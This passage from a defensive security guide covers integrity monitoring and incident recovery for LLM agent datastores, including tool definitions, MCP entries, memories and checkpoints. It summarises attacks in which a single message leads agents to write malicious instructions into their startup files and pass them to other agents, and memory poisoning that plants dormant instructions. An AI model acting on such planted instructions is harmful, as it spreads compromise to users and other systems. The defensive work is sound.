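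Isolation can also protect an agent's configuration from the agent itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single message led agents to write malicious instructions into their own startup files and pass them on to other agents. The most specific warning in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. A temporary sandbox that prevented writes to the real configuration reduced it to zero. Such a sandbox works for startup files, which the agent doesn't need to change, but not for memories that it has to keep.

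### Detecting changes

A version history lets an administrator restore an earlier prompt or tool, but it may miss changes made directly in the database, as in Open WebUI. The operator therefore also needs a reference copy outside the datastore.

A scheduled job can hash every tool definition, prompt and workflow graph in the database and compare each hash with that of the approved copy. It should raise an alert if a record is new, changed or missing. The job should also cover MCP server entries, including definitions from outside suppliers. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) warns that these definitions may not stay harmless. If staff change these records only through occasional releases, someone can investigate every unexpected alert.

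An hourly job could miss a tool that an attacker changes and restores between checks. A database audit log can record each write as it happens, as long as people who can edit the records can't also edit the log. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends such separation of duties against insiders, along with audit logs and approval workflows.

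If employees write new tools every day, staff would soon ignore alerts about them. The application could instead send a copy of every saved tool to a separate store, and the job could compare those copies with the database. The job would then detect changes made directly in the database without raising an alert each time someone used the editor. It would not detect a malicious tool saved with a stolen login.

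The agent creates memories and checkpoints as it works, so there is no approved copy to compare them with. Screening their contents is unreliable. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defences that check memories as the agent saves them become much less effective when the attack goes beyond direct corruption, for example by planting an instruction that stays dormant until a particular context appears. The operator would need logs of requests or queries to find a forged row.

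### Recovering after a compromise

The operator should stop the agent, save a copy of the datastore and logs for investigators, and install the update. The update doesn't remove malicious records, and loading one could restart the attack, so the agent should stay offline until someone has checked the records.

Definitions are the easiest to repair. The operator can restore them from the approved copies and remove any that nobody recognises. The operator should also check user accounts, permissions, MCP server entries and stored settings, such as the logging addresses that STAR Labs attached to LiteLLM keys.

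Checkpoints need more care because an investigator who opens them with the unsafe loader could run the attacker's command. It is safer to examine the raw bytes, or to load copies in strict mode on an isolated machine without credentials. Strict mode won't reveal a false amount or a fake approval, so the investigator also has to compare the expense claims with the company's accounting records.

A poisoned memory can keep causing errors until someone corrects it. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a temporary payment procedure for a supplier but omits its expiry date, so the procedure becomes a permanent rule. Deleting one entry may not be enough if the agent has copied or summarised it elsewhere. Xu and colleagues argue that stored state needs controls on provenance, isolation and revocability. If each memory has a record of its sources, the operator can find and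 delete everything that came from a malicious document.

Restoring a clean backup is simpler, but it loses legitimate work and can repeat actions, such as paying a claim twice. Before restarting unfinished runs, the operator should check them against outside systems.

LangChain advises operators in the GitHub Advisory Database to replace credentials if they suspect a compromise. For exposed servers, Clark's rule of replacing credentials even without confirmed theft is safer, because an attacker can read secrets or use a forged row without changing a stored record. Operators should replace every secret that the database or the server process could read, including cloud credentials and signing keys. They should remove the attacker's access first, or the attacker could steal the new credentials too.

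Logs can help show what happened. Dholakia and Jaffer published a query that searches PostgreSQL's history for signs of the LiteLLM attack, and Clark suggests checking model providers' bills for use from unfamiliar addresses. If the query finds nothing, that is weak evidence of safety when the database didn't keep a full history. If the attacker may have run commands, the operator should rebuild the server from a clean image, because cleaning the datastore would not remove a backdoor in the program files.
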